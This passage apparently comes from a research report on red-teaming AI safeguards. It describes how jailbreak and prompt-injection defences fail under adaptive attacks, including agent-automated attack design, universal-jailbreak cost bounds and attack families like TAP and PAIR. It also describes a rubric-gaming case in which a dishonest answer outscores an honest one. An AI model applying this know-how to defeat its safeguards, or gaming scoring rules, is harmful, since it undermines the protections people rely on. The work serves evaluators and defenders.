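A defence usually stays as published, while attacks keep improving. Circuit breakers are an example. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100 per cent success rate on both released models by making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. That attack alters the numbers a model converts its input into, so it needs access to the model's internals. Attacks that use ordinary text took longer to reach that rate. In 2025, a new objective from Geisler and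 colleagues raised the standard text attack's success rate from 2 to 23 per cent, and later that year Nasr and colleagues reached 100 per cent. The requests and judges differed between these experiments, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but text attacks clearly improved.

AI agents can now do some of the work of improving attacks. For *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents more than 30 published attack algorithms, a script that scored new ones, and a fixed computing budget. The agents wrote a new algorithm, tested it, read the results and tried again, for about 100 rounds. They developed their methods on unrelated models, with the practice task of making the model output random tokens. The researchers then tried the best methods on the larger version of MetaSecAlign, the hardened model that Nasr and colleagues had also attacked. On 50 new test cases, the best of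 these made the model output the attacker's chosen word every time.

The size of the improvement depends on which earlier methods are used for comparison. When the work came out in March 2026, the best earlier method had reached 56 per cent, and the abstract of *Claudini* on the ICML conference site still gives that figure. The current version of the paper compares the agents' methods with automatically tuned earlier methods, the best of which reaches 82 per cent.

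Something similar happened with the project's other target, a safety filter from OpenAI. The conference abstract reports success rates of at most 10 per cent for existing attacks and 40 per cent for the agents' best. The current version reports 48 and 80 per cent. The filter is the same model in both, so most of the difference presumably comes from how the researchers ran or measured the attacks. An evaluator who saw only the 10 per cent figure would have thought the filter much stronger than the 48 per cent figure suggests.

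*Claudini* reports that the agents mostly recombined and tuned known methods and rarely produced new ideas. Their algorithms also need access to the target's internals, which an outsider attacking a commercial model does not have. But a defence that survived every published attack in 2025 had not been tested against these algorithms, and producing them did not require inventing a new kind of attack.

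Results from extensive human testing can also go out of date. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make a prototype answer ten forbidden questions with one universal jailbreak, and none succeeded. In a later public demonstration with eight questions, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a clearly universal jailbreak. This does not prove that the prototype was beatable, since it was a different system that also refused many harmless requests. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has since reported that a fully automated method beat these safeguards, which had mostly withstood thousands of hours of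 human red-teaming.

In cryptography, experts had studied the encryption scheme SIKE for about a decade when researchers broke it in 2022. Even skilled experts can therefore miss a fatal weakness after years of study. Other schemes have lasted much longer, so SIKE alone doesn't show how often this happens.

### Why these cases may overstate the failure rate

Attackers in the two re-tests beat all 25 defences. If those defences were a random sample, the calculation behind the rule of three would imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that skilled attackers can beat at least 89 per cent of similar defences. They are not a random sample, and most of the reasons for that push the success rate up.

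The most obvious source of bias is publication. Researchers who break a defence can publish the result, but those who try for a month and fail usually have nothing to submit. If researchers had failed against another 25 defences without publishing, the true share of attacked defences that were broken would be a half. Tramèr and colleagues guarded against this within their own study by reporting every defence on their original list, but they could not rule out having unintentionally picked defences that looked breakable.

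Nasr and colleagues left out a class of defences, such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so an injected instruction cannot add a step to the plan. They skipped these because their attack was certain to fail in most of their chosen scenarios. They add that such defences suit only some tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful, which is a fair reason to want a different test. But the omission means that the score of 12 out of 12 excludes the designs most likely to survive.

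Many of the original tests were also weak. At least three of the 13 papers from the 2020 study contained no adaptive evaluation. Schwinn and colleagues say that most heuristic defences (those without a proof) eventually failed, often against standard attacks that already existed when the defences appeared. So the record partly reflects poor testing. Defences that independent experts have attacked hard from the start should be counted separately, but there are too few of them to give a failure rate.

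Finally, the attackers were unusually good. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both re-tests, and in 2018 Carlini had also helped to break the defences with obfuscated gradients. The 25 cases therefore show how defences fare against some of the world's best attackers. That is the right comparison for a claim that nobody can beat a defence, but it overstates the danger from a casual user who tries for an afternoon.

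### Defences that kept some of their robustness

Adversarial training, which trains a model to resist attacks generated against it as it learns, has lasted better than most defences. Mixup Inference fell from 57 to 43.9 per cent accuracy, but the adversarially trained model it was added to scored 42.5 per cent on its own, so nearly all the remaining robustness came from adversarial training. Adding another defence can also undo that robustness. The k-Winners Take All model in the table was adversarially trained too, and its accuracy ended near zero.

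This robustness is limited to the kind of attack used in training, such as small changes to pixels. It also depends on generating new attacks as the model changes. Nasr and colleagues found that training language models on a set of old attacks gave no comparable protection, and they attribute the failures of StruQ and MetaSecAlign to this.

Certified defences go further and prove that no change within a stated limit can alter the result. Schwinn and colleagues describe the relationship in terms of bounds. Let δ* be the largest change in the output that any permitted change to the input can cause. Then:

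damage done by the best attack found ≤ δ* ≤ limit proved by the certificate

A failed attack gives only a low lower bound on δ*, so δ* could still be high. A certificate gives an upper bound without a search, so a better attack cannot overturn it. Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 images, and a certificate covers 35 others. The attack failed on the remaining 25, but no certificate covers them, so the quality of the search matters only for those images.

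In practice, the gap between the two bounds is wide. Most certification methods either could not handle large datasets or needed a great deal of extra computation, and language models make both problems worse. Rando and colleagues add that proofs require a precise limit on the attacker's input, which nobody has for a chatbot that accepts any text. A certificate also covers only attacks within its stated limit, so a proof about small pixel changes does not cover rotations of the image.

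Some newer defences put the protection outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to steal secrets from a model's instructions. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The only one that didn't leak used a filter in ordinary program code to check each reply before the user saw it, and it withstood 15,000 attacks. Those attacks built on one another, so they count as far fewer than 15,000 independent trials. The attacker's goal was also narrow, and a program can check for a known secret much more easily than for harmful advice.

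*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports another defence that held up, one that controls an agent's actions from outside the model. The original attack succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time and the adaptive attack 2.6 per cent. The paper calls these results preliminary, and they rest on a sample of three. The drop is another reason for caution, because an adaptive attacker can always reuse the original attack, so a well-run adaptive attack should do at least as well. The difference is either noise or the result of a poor adaptive attack.

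### Choosing a prior from these cases

It seems reasonable to start with a probability of 80 to 95 per cent that a skilled attacker who knows a new defence's design can do much better than its designers' tests suggested. This prior applies to defences that have no proof, leave the model to deal with the attacker's text, and have been tested only by their designers. The range is a judgement that makes some allowance for unpublished failures, and the prior should be lower for a defence built like CaMeL.

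All the defences behind this figure had already done well in their designers' tests. An evaluator who therefore starts at a 90 per cent probability that a new defence can be broken should not lower that estimate because it also passed its designers' tests, since that would count the same evidence twice. The estimate should change only after a new search. If a search like Nasr and colleagues', with a detection probability of 69 per cent, finds nothing, and false successes are impossible, the estimate falls from 90 to 74 per cent. If the detection probability were 90 per cent instead, the estimate would fall to 47 per cent.

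The figure does not apply directly to a harder objective. In both re-tests, the attacker could usually work out a separate attack for each image or scenario. The red team with the 1,000 candidates was looking for one jailbreak that works on most of its requests. A defence can fail on every request without any single jailbreak working on most of them, so the prior should be lower for this objective, but these cases do not show by how much. The evidence on universal jailbreaks is thinner and more mixed. About 3,700 hours of testing produced one against Anthropic's classifiers, which an automated attack later defeated, while Timm and colleagues found dozens against some commercial models and none against two others.

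These cases also don't show how a defence will do when its owner keeps repairing it. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout the demonstration, but points out that in normal use it could update them when someone gets through and watch for people who repeatedly trigger them.

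## Expressing an unbeaten result as a minimum cost or effort

All 25 defences in the two re-tests did worse when somebody attacked them harder than their designers had. A developer deciding whether to release a model may therefore want to know how much work it would take to beat the safeguards, as well as whether anyone could. Evaluators can report the hours or dollars a successful search took, but after a failed search they can report only a minimum, which depends on assumptions about the attacker that are easy to miss.

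### Searches that stop before they succeed

A red team that attacks an assistant for 20 hours and then gives up knows that success would have taken it more than 20 hours, but not how many more. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, because they know only that those patients lived past the end of the trial.

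Averaging censored times in the ordinary way underestimates the mean time to success. Suppose a team runs five campaigns of up to 20 hours each. One succeeds after 12 hours and the other four run out of time. Averaging only the successes gives 12 hours, and counting the four failures as successes at 20 hours gives 18.4 hours. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the best estimate of the mean is the total hours worked divided by the number of successes, which is 92 hours.

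If all five campaigns fail, the team has no successes to divide by, but it can still calculate a lower limit. Let m be the mean time to success. With a constant chance per hour, the probability that T hours of work produce no success is e^(−T/m). For the team's 100 hours, this probability falls to 5 per cent when m is about 33 hours. If the true mean were any shorter, five failures would have been less than 5 per cent likely, so 33 hours is the 95 per cent lower limit on the mean. (This is the rule of three again, with hours in place of attempts.)

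An attacker may succeed well before the mean time of 33 hours. One with exactly that mean has a 3 per cent chance of succeeding in the first hour, a 26 per cent chance within ten hours, and a 50 per cent chance within 23 hours.

The calculation also depends on why campaigns stop. It works if every campaign stops at a fixed budget. If the developer instead patches the model whenever a campaign seems close to succeeding, the campaigns that would have succeeded soonest end early, and the limit comes out too high.

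### When the chance of success changes

Treating 100 hours of work as the same whether five people work 20 hours each or one person works all 100 assumes a constant chance of success per hour. This assumption fails if attackers learn as they go. If a target takes 24 hours to understand, and an attack then succeeds in another two hours on average, the true mean is 26 hours. All five 20-hour campaigns would fail, and the team would wrongly report with 95 per cent confidence that the mean is at least 33 hours. One person working for 100 hours would almost certainly have succeeded.

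Attackers' chance of success can also fall over time, if they try their best ideas first and then run out of them. In that case, five fresh starts are a better test than one long campaign. The next table uses the Weibull distribution, a standard family of curves, to show how much this matters. Every entry is a 95 per cent lower limit on the mean time to success, calculated from 100 hours of attack without a success.

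| Chance of success per hour | Five 20-hour campaigns | One 100-hour campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to the time already spent | 23 hours | 51 hours |
| Stays constant | 33 hours | 33 hours |
| Halves whenever the time spent quadruples | 111 hours | 22 hours |

The team cannot tell from the failures alone which row is right. Positive controls can help, because they let the team measure how long its successes take. If most take more than 20 hours, 20-hour failures on the real target are weak evidence.

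A team that knows nothing about the pattern can still set lower limits on the time to success. After five failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on a campaign's success rate is still 45 per cent, so the median time to success is more than 20 hours and the mean is at least 11 hours. The limit on the mean is much weaker than before, but it holds in the example with the 24 hours of groundwork.

Assumptions about how attackers learn during a campaign don't account for better tools. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, to test how well AI models can hack. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)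 reports that two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168.

The network was easier to attack than a real one in some ways, since nobody was watching for intruders and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, anyone who had calculated a minimum cost from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have had a figure for attackers using that model, but would have learned very little from it about attackers using the next one.

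### What FAR.AI tested

The AI Security Leaderboard also expresses its zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, discussed earlier, as a minimum cost. FAR.AI, the research non-profit that runs the leaderboard, built the 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided candidates from more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques.

Running every candidate jailbreak on every request would have been too expensive, so FAR.AI tested them in three stages. In each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), it first tested a candidate on eight harmful requests. If the candidate succeeded on at least half, it was tested on 24 different requests, where it again had to succeed on at least half. Candidates that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests in the domain, and the 75 per cent threshold for a universal jailbreak applied only at this final stage.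 The first stage would rarely discard a good candidate, since one that works on exactly three-quarters of requests would pass it about 97 per cent of the time.

FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives these results:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
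| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), rounds the last figure to $14,000. It adds that the cost for Grok 4.5 fell to $24 in cyber, and that the figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

In biology, one of the five domains, the cost tables in FAR.AI's technical report show no universal jailbreak on any of the four models, so Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro get the same bound there as the other two. The gap between strong and weak models comes entirely from the other four domains.

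### Where the $14,200 comes from

An appendix to the technical report imagines an attacker who tries candidates in random order until one proves to be universal. Leaving out a correction for near-duplicates, the attacker's average cost is:

cost per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried per success

For a model with known jailbreaks, FAR.AI estimates the last term from the successes. For an unbeaten model, zero successes would make the cost infinite, so FAR.AI uses the largest expected number of successes that is still compatible with finding none. By the rule of three, that number is about 3, or one success in every 500 candidates if the calculation covers all 1,500.

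The attacker also has to make sure that a candidate really is universal. FAR.AI calculates that this takes 103 attempts. With that many, a candidate that works exactly 75 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of being accepted as better than that, and one that works 85 per cent of the time has an 80 per cent chance. Testing 500 candidates 103 times each takes about 51,500 attempts, so a total of $14,200 implies about 28 cents per attempt. (If the calculation covers only the 1,000 random candidates, it implies 41 cents.)

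The bound is the same for all 12 unbeaten combinations of model and domain. The formula uses the cost of an attempt on each model, which depends on the provider's prices and the length of the replies, so one would expect the bounds to differ. FAR.AI seems to have applied a single ceiling to all of them.

The number of attempts per candidate is a more serious problem. FAR.AI's main cost table is for an attacker who screens each candidate with eight attempts and runs the full test only on those that succeed at least half the time. On a well-defended model, hardly any candidates should pass this screen. The formula then gives about eight attempts per candidate instead of 103, and the bound falls to about $1,100. Yet the published bound is $14,200 with or without the screen, and it barely changes as the screen grows from one attempt to 30. It therefore appears to be the bound for an attacker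 who runs the full test on every candidate.

That affects the comparison between models, because the thrifty attacker's costs on the weaker models do reflect the savings from screening. To make the figures comparable, the next table uses FAR.AI's median over the five domains for the two weaker models.

| Attacker | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Two unbeaten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the full test on every candidate | $925 | $3,300 | above $14,200 |
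| Screens first | $164 | $393 | above about $1,100, by the formula |

On these figures, the unbeaten models cost at least 15 times as much to jailbreak as Grok 4.5 for the first attacker and at least 7 times as much for the second. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ratios are about 4 and 3. The true gaps could be far larger, since the last column contains only minimums, but these data don't establish the "more than a hundredfold" gap that FAR.AI reports. FAR.AI gets that gap by comparing the $14,200 with $58 for Grok 4.5, a figure that does not appear in the cost tables. The $58 may come from a simpler measure defined in the appendix, FAR.AI's total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

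The technical report also says, with 95 per cent confidence, that an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak if one exists. The formula bounds only the average cost, so it doesn't support a claim about what each attacker will have to spend. If the average were exactly $14,200, one attacker in 14 would succeed within the first $1,000.

### Attackers the bound does not cover

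The bound assumes that attackers choose at random from candidates like FAR.AI's. Finding nothing in 1,000 uniform draws from 100 million combinations would still leave room for the 300,000 working jailbreaks mentioned earlier, and an attacker with a good idea of where to look could find one at a small fraction of the average cost of a random search. (FAR.AI's draws were not quite uniform, because it spread them evenly over 23 core strategies.)

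FAR.AI's expert had that knowledge, as the counts for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show. All 500 of the expert's candidates failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence that the two models resist this kind of attacker, but 500 failures are also compatible with a success rate of 0.6 per cent, or one in 167. If the $14,200 figure assumes one success in 500 candidates, the same calculation for the expert's candidates alone, at one in 167, gives about $4,700.

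Both calculations also treat every candidate as an independent trial, although the candidates share techniques and many probably fail for the same reasons. FAR.AI corrects for near-duplicates only among successful candidates, so the correction cannot lower the bound for an unbeaten model.

FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to the target's replies because running them for every candidate and request would have cost too much. That saving is sensible in an evaluation that compares several models, but an attacker has to succeed against only one. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker adapts over a conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that multi-turn attacks raised the success rate from the low single digits to nearly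 25 per cent against GPT-5.4 and to between 11 and 16 per cent against Anthropic's models.

Cisco's percentages do not carry over to the two models that FAR.AI failed to beat, because Cisco tested earlier models and was not looking for universal jailbreaks. Adapting did not always help, as multi-turn attacks did worse than single prompts against all three of Amazon's models. Still, Cisco's results show that a low success rate for fixed prompts is a poor guide to how well a model will withstand an attacker who adapts.

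The judge's errors also weaken the bound, especially in biology, where it missed 20 of the 60 real successes in a hand-labelled sample. If it missed a third of the successes for every candidate, even a perfect jailbreak would score below the 75 per cent bar. The miss rate must vary, because FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3. But some of the zeros in biology may reflect the judge more than the safeguards. The sample also contained no real successes from Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so nobody has measured how often the judge misses successes on a well-defended model.

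Finally, a dollar bound depends on the provider's prices. If a provider halved the price of its model, the minimum cost of attacking the model would also halve, even though its safeguards hadn't changed.

### Expert hours at AISI

AISI measures effort in its red-teamers' working time. Its results are the times its attacks actually took, rather than minimums, because it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the jailbreak must elicit forbidden information with roughly the same accuracy as a similarly capable model without safeguards.

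The rise from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours mentioned earlier was between two leading models released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

The red-teamer found and applied an already public vulnerability to break the first model, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. The 10 minutes leave out the time somebody else spent discovering the public vulnerability, and if someone published the new jailbreak, the second model might also take 10 minutes. AISI's comparison is a good measure of how long an expert would have needed to break each model at the time, but it may overstate how much harder the second model was to attack from scratch.

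The figures also seem to come from one campaign per model. If the chance of success per hour was constant in each campaign, a 40-fold difference between two single times is compatible with anything from almost no difference in the mean times to a ratio of about 1,600. AISI attributes the difference to new layers of safeguards that the developers of the best-defended models had added in the meantime, which makes a real improvement much more likely than the statistics alone do.

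The time also depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. He attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of requests. Some safeguards, such as a separate monitoring model, may cover only one category. A report that gave only the five-hour figure would have overstated the time needed for the other categories by a factor of about 30.

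Differences between companies can be almost as large. Davies says that some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. He calls time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on the team's skill, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. It also doesn't include the work that went into tools the team had already built. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes AISI's experts using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts, and an attacker without such a tool would first have to write one.

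The same article reports that in 2026 the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Compared with Davies's 10 minutes for categories other than biology, this suggests that strong protection has spread to cyber on at least some models. But Davies also says that his team at AISI came up with more sophisticated attacks every time defenders made progress, so six hours of its work in 2026 may represent a stronger defence than six hours would have a year earlier. Measuring the difference would require running the old attacks on the new model or the new attacks on the old one.

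The hours and dollars spent on a search measure only what it takes to discover a jailbreak. Reusing it, or using one that somebody else found, may take almost no time or money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a system for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the system scores ease of discovery and ease of deployment separately, each from zero to three, along with how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker and how widely it applies. A universal jailbreak that cost $14,200 to find would cost each of 1,000 users about $14 if they shared the bill, and nothing if the finder posted it online.

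## Planning an evaluation around objectives nobody has beaten

A minimum cost describes one search for one objective, but a team preparing to release a model may have dozens of objectives and a limited budget. It needs to know which null results it can rely on. A list of passes and fails won't show this, so the team should record a status for each objective and use it to decide what to do next.

### A status for every objective

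| Status | What the team has | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Untried | No search yet | Check that success is attainable, then run a cheap search |
| Searched without a control | A null result with an unknown q1 | Run the same search on targets known to be beatable |
| Searched with a measured q1 and a stated budget | A null result with a known weight | Update the odds, then stop if they are low enough for the stakes or try a different kind of attack |
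| Beaten | At least one success that a person has checked | Repair the target, rerun the winning attack and variants of it, and keep the old version as a control |
| Proved within a threat model | A proof covering every permitted attack | Check the proof's assumptions and attack outside its limits |

On a pass/fail sheet, every row except "beaten" would read "pass". The team would then have no reason to run a control for one objective, change the attack for another, or look outside the limits of a proof. "Fail" also doesn't show whether one attempt in 20 succeeded or one in 2,000.

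The record should include the measured q1 beside the zero. If the only search so far had a q1 of 10 per cent, the objective still counts as untried, because that search would probably have failed even if the objective could be beaten. Each entry should also include the version of the target, the attack, the budget and the judge, because a change in any of them can make the result obsolete.

### One model, several statuses

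FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreaks on two models, one of which was Claude Fable 5. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, reports 620 confirmed harmful completions from Claude Fable 5. Franco heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence and did the work independently of Anthropic, the model's developer.

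The study used 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. TAP grows a tree of rewritten prompts and prunes the weak branches, PAIR rewrites a prompt repeatedly in response to refusals, and PAP rewords a request persuasively without feedback. The fourth family applies fixed disguises such as encodings. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the reply as harmful.

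| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 667 of 7,826 (8.5%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.0%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.8%) |
| PAIR | 333 of 4,346 (7.7%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.7%) | not run |
| PAP | 235 of 7,826 (3.0%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.4%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.6%) |
| Fixed disguises | 80 of 46,956 (0.2%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | not run |

The 620 successes do not contradict FAR.AI's null result, because the objectives differ. Each of Franco's attacks had to get a harmful answer to only one request and could use a prompt written for that request, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work on most requests. The attacks also differ, since FAR.AI used only fixed jailbreaks and most of Franco's successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. These two studies cannot separate the effect of the harder objective from that of the weaker attack.

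So Fable 5 needs at least three entries. The first is the single-request objective, which has been beaten. The second is the universal objective tested with fixed jailbreaks. Nobody has measured q1 for that search on a well-defended model. The third is the universal objective tested with adaptive attacks, which neither study tried.

Franco marks the attacks that Fable 5.1 never faced as "not run", because a zero would suggest that the model had resisted them. The PAIR result for Fable 5 is also incomplete, because a software bug stopped the campaign after 27 of 55 subcategories and left five of the ten harm categories untried.

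Pooling the families would hide this. Fable 5's 620 successes came from 66,374 attempts, a rate of 0.9 per cent, but about 70 per cent of those attempts used the fixed disguises, which hardly ever work.

A team also has to distinguish how often attempts succeed from how many objectives anyone has ever beaten. Reflection, the developer of the open-weight model Beam, describes its own safety tests in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It ran each test conversation three times and found that Beam refused harmful requests, or redirected the user, 88.9 per cent of the time. The other 11.1 per cent could be the same requests failing in all three runs, or different requests failing in each. Between 11 and 33 per cent of the requests therefore got past Beam at least once, and someone who can retry cares about that figure more than the average. (Reflection counts even vague answers as failures,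 so neither figure is a rate of actual harm.)

### Ordering objectives from easy to hard

Trying easy objectives before hard ones can reveal a faulty search. Reflection tested how well Beam can hack, using 50 challenges from the security company Irregular: 14 easy, 21 medium, 14 hard and one expert. In this test, Beam does the searching and each challenge is a target. Beam could use up to 1,000 commands per challenge and got no partial credit.

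Beam failed the expert challenge, but another model in the comparison solved it, so success was possible and the limit lay in Beam or in its harness (the software that lets a model use tools). The harness may be the problem, because Beam solved the second-highest number of hard challenges but only nine of the 14 easy ones, while most of the models solved all or nearly all of the easy ones.

Reflection acknowledges that it did not tune the harness for cybersecurity and that a stronger one could raise the score significantly. It argues that the drop from medium to hard challenges is too large for a stronger harness to change the overall conclusion. Reading the logs of the five failures on easy challenges would be a quick way to check.

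Partial scores help to interpret failures on the hard objectives. Suppose the red team with the 1,000 candidates had recorded how many requests each candidate got usable answers to. Two very different logs could lie behind the same 40 easy successes and no hard ones:

| Candidates that drew | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| At least one disallowed reply | 40 | 40 |
| Usable answers to at least a quarter of the requests | 12 | 2 |
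| Usable answers to at least half | 4 | 0 |
| Usable answers to more than three-quarters | 0 | 0 |

In log A, about a third of the candidates survive each step. If that rate held, the team would expect 1.3 successes on the hardest objective, with a 26 per cent chance of none. Testing another 2,250 random candidates would then give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. In log B, only one candidate in 20 survives the first step. On that trend, about one candidate in 200,000 would meet the hardest objective, so a slightly longer search would probably still fail, and the team needs a better one.

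These projections rest on very small counts, and the trend could change for the strongest attacks if some safeguard responds only to them. The projections are good enough for choosing the next search but not for claiming that the assistant is safe.

### Reading the score against the budget

If the best score so far is still rising when a search ends, the team stopped early. A score that has leveled off could reflect a limit of the target or of the search, and for random search it is weak evidence of either.

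If candidates are independent random draws and no two scores tie, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the best. The best therefore has a 50 per cent chance of appearing in the first half, leaving the curve flat for the last 500 candidates. Another 1,000 candidates would also have a 50 per cent chance of including a new best, though it might be only slightly better. A red team that stops a random search because the curve has levelled off will often stop too soon.

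Flat curves can also mislead when the optimiser works step by step. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a coding agent's harness. They scored each version on 30 tasks, checking whether the agent's code worked and whether it blocked a known exploit. They were looking for better harnesses rather than attacks, but the same question applies to their curves.

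In a simplified version of the search, the best security score rose from 56.7 to 76.7 per cent in the first generation and stayed there for the next two. A fuller version, which edited different parts of the harness separately and planned the work for each task, reached 93.3 per cent on the same tasks, so the plateau was a limit of the simpler search. The fuller version's harness also beat the original on two sets of tasks the search never used, which means the improvement was not just overfitting.

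A red team can test a plateau by running a different kind of search on the same target. It can also run the original search on a positive control, a target where it knows higher scores are possible. If the curve flattens there too, the search is probably the problem.

Franco found that TAP's first step produced 247 of 477 successes on Fable 5. Franco doesn't explain why this total differs from the 393 confirmed successes. Franco concludes that extra steps gain an attacker little, but TAP ran for only three steps, so the results can't show what a much longer search would find. Early successes on single requests also reveal little about how long a universal jailbreak would take.

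### Building on earlier winners

The search for candidates that meet a harder objective should start from those that met the easier one. In log A, the red team would have its optimiser modify the four candidates that drew usable answers to half the requests. This gives the optimiser a signal from the start.

The team has to confirm any apparent winner on requests it did not use for selection. Suppose a candidate really works on 60 per cent of requests, and the team tests it on 20. The candidate has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on at least 16, which would appear to pass the 75 per cent bar. If the optimiser produces 40 such candidates, about two will pass by luck.

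Some campaigns should still start from scratch, because the four winners may share a technique that works on half the requests and can never work on more. But fresh starts protect only against bad luck, and don't help if the optimiser cannot find the weakness. Suppose the search succeeded in nine of ten control campaigns, and the team starts with an 80 per cent probability that the assistant is weak. If the team also allows a 20 per cent chance that any weakness is one this optimiser never finds, one failed campaign lowers that 80 per cent probability to 57 per cent, and three lower it only to 46. Without that allowance, three failures would lower it to 4 per cent. After a few failures, switching to a different kind of attack is usually better than running the same one again.

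### Where to spend the next budget

More budget should generally go where the stakes are highest and the searches so far had the lowest q1. Suppose two objectives each started with an 80 per cent chance of being beatable. The first has survived a search with a q1 of 90 per cent, which lowers that chance to 29 per cent. The second has survived a search with a q1 of only 10 per cent, which lowers it to 78 per cent. A new, independent search with a q1 of 50 per cent would then have a 14 per cent chance of finding a weakness in the first objective and a 39 per cent chance in the second. If the searches cost the same, the money should go to the first objective only if a weakness there would be at least 2.7 times as harmful as one in the second.

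This advice assumes that the team has a good search. If the only search available for the poorly tested objective still has a q1 of 10 per cent, it will find a weakness 8 per cent of the time, and the better-tested objective becomes the better choice. The team could also spend the money on improving the search.

A control is sometimes more useful than another attack. The team in the earlier example thinks its optimiser is equally likely to have a q1 of 90 or 10 per cent. After one failure on the real target, it estimates a 67 per cent chance that the target is weak. A second attack has a 12 per cent chance of succeeding, and if it fails, the estimate drops only to 62 per cent. If the team runs a control instead and it succeeds, the estimate drops to 42 per cent. If the control fails, the estimate rises to 77 per cent, and the team learns that it should replace the optimiser before running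 more attacks.

### Stopping rules

Before starting, the team should decide how large each campaign will be, how many it will run, and what will end one early. Otherwise, it can stop at a convenient moment or drop a campaign that was going badly.

A stopping rule also has to cover runs that break down. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had registered a plan to extend one experiment from 20 tasks to 30, but they stopped with six of the ten new tasks finished because one run failed on length and a safety filter blocked three others. They recorded the extension as "not executed" and its registered predictions as unscored. They also left the six finished results out of their totals. Three of the four missing tasks were of a type that often produced no successes, so including only the finished ones would have raised the success rate.

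For the 1,000-candidate example, a reasonable plan would be:

1. Check that the model without safeguards can give usable answers to more than three-quarters of the requests, and reread the replies to the 40 easy winners for successes the judge missed.
2. Run ten control campaigns of 1,000 candidates each on copies of the assistant with planted weaknesses. If fewer than seven succeed, improve the search before going on.
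3. Run six campaigns of the same size on the real assistant, three starting from the best earlier candidates and three from scratch.
4. Stop if a success holds up on fresh requests. Otherwise, stop when the six campaigns have used their budget, whatever the curves look like.

The controls must start in the same ways as the real campaigns, because q1 may differ between the two kinds of start. If the curves are still rising at the end, the team should record that beside the null result and plan another round with its own budget. The threshold of seven is a judgement, and a team with more at stake should raise it.

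### Scoring rules as objectives

The same record can be used when the target is a scoring rule. Qin and colleagues tested rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer. Developers increasingly have language models write rubrics and then use the marks to train other models.

In each task, the supplied evidence doesn't support the requested conclusion, so an honest answer has to say so. One model writes a rubric, and another tries to write a dishonest answer that scores well on it. The attack succeeds if the second model's answer scores at least as high as an honest one and a separate verifier finds that this answer breaks the task's written honesty requirements.

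In one case, the evidence contained no trials of whether ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the question required a percentage. The rubric gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. A dishonest answer giving that figure scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

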